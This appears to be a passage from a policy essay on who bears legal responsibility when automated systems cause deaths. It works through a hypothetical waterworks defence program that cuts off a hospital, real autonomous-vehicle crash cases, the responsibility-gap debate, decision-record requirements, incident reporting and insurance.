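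Juries may still dislike companies weighing deaths against costs. In a study published in 2000, *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?*, the economist Kip Viscusi gave about 500 people invented car-safety cases. They tended to award higher punitive damages against companies that had made this comparison, even when those companies had put a high value on life. Lawyers may therefore advise an owner not to write down the weights its system uses. That would be a mistake, because the weights are in the software anyway and a court can order the owner to produce them.

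The taskforce thinks a professional could also be negligent for failing to use AI. If automatic defence becomes normal at waterworks, an engineer who rejects it may have to explain why.

### Prosecutions and blame for the nearest person

A regulator can fine the water company under security or safety law, but the money goes to the state rather than the family. Criminal law is more likely to divide the blame unfairly. A British court can convict a company of corporate manslaughter if senior managers played a substantial part in a gross failure that killed someone. German criminal law applies only to individuals, though authorities can impose administrative fines on companies. A German prosecutor who wants a conviction therefore has to find a person to charge, and may choose the supervisor because the shift log identifies them.

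The best-known prosecution of this kind followed the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

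In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure in an automated system, which protects the system and its maker. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where a control-panel light misled operators into thinking a valve had closed.

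The supervisor at the pumping station fits Elish's description well. The supervisor had two minutes to cancel, during another alarm, and so had little real control, though the log would record a chance to intervene. Vasquez is a less clear example because she had only one task, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause while also criticising Uber and Arizona. Elish's evidence comes from a few striking accidents, so it can't show how often operators take the blame for others.

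A recent verdict instead divided responsibility between the manufacturer and the driver. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla owes $42.6m, its share of $129m in compensation, plus $200m in punitive damages, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, blaming McGee's recklessness, and the appeal was still pending in November, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

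Under the new EU rules, a manufacturer in Tesla's position could owe the victims the whole $129m, because a third party's fault doesn't reduce its liability. It probably wouldn't owe punitive damages.

The verdict may not resolve much yet, because Tesla has since settled other cases out of court. These include one involving a fire truck, which ended just before a jury could decide (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*, 2026), and one over a fatal crash in 2023 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). Settlements compensate people but give other manufacturers no ruling to follow.

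### The responsibility gap

Elish worries that the wrong person gets the blame, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame. In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so after a while neither its maker nor its operator meets that condition. If the defence software had learned after installation to treat rarely seen laptops as dangerous, no engineer would have written that rule and no manager would have approved it.

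Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap in responsibility would come from human choices, not the technology. The pumping station's owner chose to install software that keeps learning, and could have frozen it between updates or forbidden it to stop pumps. Her argument works well in this case because even a completely unpredictable program could not have cut off the hospital without permission to stop the pumps. It is weaker for a car that must respond immediately and has no safe option to fall back on.

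John Danaher accepts part of Matthias's worry. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), he argues that after a robot causes harm, people will look for somebody who deserves punishment and may find nobody. Strict liability can provide compensation for the patient's family, but it doesn't identify anyone who deserves punishment. Punishing a supervisor just because there is no better candidate would be worse than punishing nobody.

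The Directive leaves a small gap, because a manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. For software, that test applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the software, so a vendor that supplies updates has to keep up with new knowledge. Countries may limit or remove this defence.

In the pumping-station case, the main problem is that five parties each bear a small share of the responsibility. All five made traceable decisions, and each can say that the patient would have lived if another had been more careful.

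### Moving responsibility to an authorised company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must agree to answer for how a car drives before the government authorises it to drive itself. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is not guilty of offences such as dangerous driving. That person must still take over when the car gives a proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The company faces fines or loss of authorisation if the car drives badly, and its managers can face prosecution if it hides safety information. In 2025 ministers planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

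A similar law for defence software would protect the supervisor from liability when the software acts alone. The supervisor would be liable only for ignoring a request after having enough time and information to judge it. Two minutes during another alarm probably did not provide that.

Holding one company responsible is harder for a waterworks than for a car, because settings may vary widely between waterworks, while cars of the same type behave alike. The vendor can't answer for harm at a hospital it doesn't know about, so the waterworks' owner is the better choice. A victim's family would then have one party to claim from, and the owner could recover money from the vendor or integrator under their contracts. A small utility would need insurance to carry that risk.

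### What the decision record should contain

All these routes depend on what an investigator can find out afterwards. The table shows the minimum record needed, with invented entries for the pumping station.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Unknown computer on the pump network, 02:14:03 |
| Confidence | 90% chance of an attack |
| Options and scores (lower is better) | Do nothing 90, block the laptop 23.5, stop the station 20 |
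| Weights in force | Poisoning 100, stopped station 20, blocked computer 1, hospital supply not scored |
| Who approved them | Vendor default, accepted by the head of operations on 12 January |
| Action | Station stopped at 02:16:05 |
| Human response | Warning displayed at 02:14:05, not opened, no cancellation |

Blocking the laptop scored 1 + (0.9 × 100 × 0.25) = 23.5, assuming that it would prevent three-quarters of the harm. Stopping the station scored only 3.5 points lower, so the software chose that. If the vendor had added four points for cutting off a hospital, the software would have blocked the laptop and the patient would have kept the water supply. An investigator could not have worked this out from a log that recorded only the alarm and the action.

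The record should also include the software version, what the supervisor's screen displayed and any random numbers the software used, so that investigators can rerun the decision with different weights. For REACT, the car system, investigators would need the random numbers because it varies its weights at random.

Decisions to do nothing matter as much as actions, but a log of actions alone would omit them. In the second version of the case, that log would be empty. Recording a decision every 30 seconds, at two kilobytes each, would take only about two gigabytes of storage a year.

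The EU AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That is too short when someone has died, because under the Product Liability Directive a family normally has three years to sue from when it learns of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, up to ten years after the product reached the market. Owners should keep the records of serious incidents for at least ten years.

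They should also keep a copy that neither the attacker nor the vendor can change. In the Key Largo case, Tesla said it did not have the full crash data, but the victims' experts recovered it from the car's computer in 2024, according to News Anyway's *How Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Vanished and What It Cost the Company* (2026). Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. German courts will be able to order suppliers and authorities that are not parties to the lawsuit to disclose evidence, so a family that sues the vendor could also obtain the water company's log.

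Good records can also clear a manufacturer. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the driver said the car had been on Autopilot, and the woman's family sued both him and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB then found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

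### Reporting and investigation

The water company would have to report the shutdown even though nobody attacked it. The EU's NIS2 directive defines an incident by its effect on a service, so a serious loss of supply should count even if the company's own defence system caused it. The company must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. Once the AI Act's reporting duties apply, the software's provider will also have to report a death within ten days if the software is high-risk under the Act.

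Reports from the company involved are not always reliable. Cruise, whose driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian, admitted in 2024 that it had given federal investigators a false report. Any death should therefore be examined by an outside body other than the authority that accepted the settings.

Aviation offers the best model for investigating these harms. Its accident investigators look for causes and do not assign blame, which makes pilots and engineers more willing to talk. The Automated Vehicles Act creates inspectors with a similar role for self-driving cars. Cybersecurity has nothing as well established. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

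Separating investigation from punishment has a drawback, because families may want the findings as evidence. Under American law, they can use the NTSB's factual reports in court but not its conclusion about probable cause. A water investigator could similarly publish the decision record and leave judges to decide who was at fault.

### Insurance

The pumping-station case could easily go uninsured, because cyber insurance often excludes bodily injury and general liability insurance often excludes losses from cyber incidents. Some cyber policies also pay only after an actual attack, so they would not cover a shutdown that followed a false alarm. In the second version, where the attack was real, the insurer might refuse to pay if a foreign government was behind it, because Lloyd's of London has required exclusions for some state-backed attacks since 2023. AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*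 (2026) warns German brokers that the new product liability law may open further gaps in business cover.

Before allowing the software to act alone, an owner should describe both versions of the case to its insurers in writing and ask which policy would pay in each.

Under a 2018 British law, when an insured self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer pays the victims first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This keeps victims out of the dispute over fault. A similar scheme for defence software would pay the patient's family within months, while the insurers of the vendor, integrator and owner argued over what the record showed.

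Insurance could also make owners careless, because the insurer pays for the harm. Insurers can limit this by making the owner bear part of each loss and by refusing cover without a complete decision record. They would see claims from many sites, so they may be the first to notice that a vendor's default weights are causing deaths.
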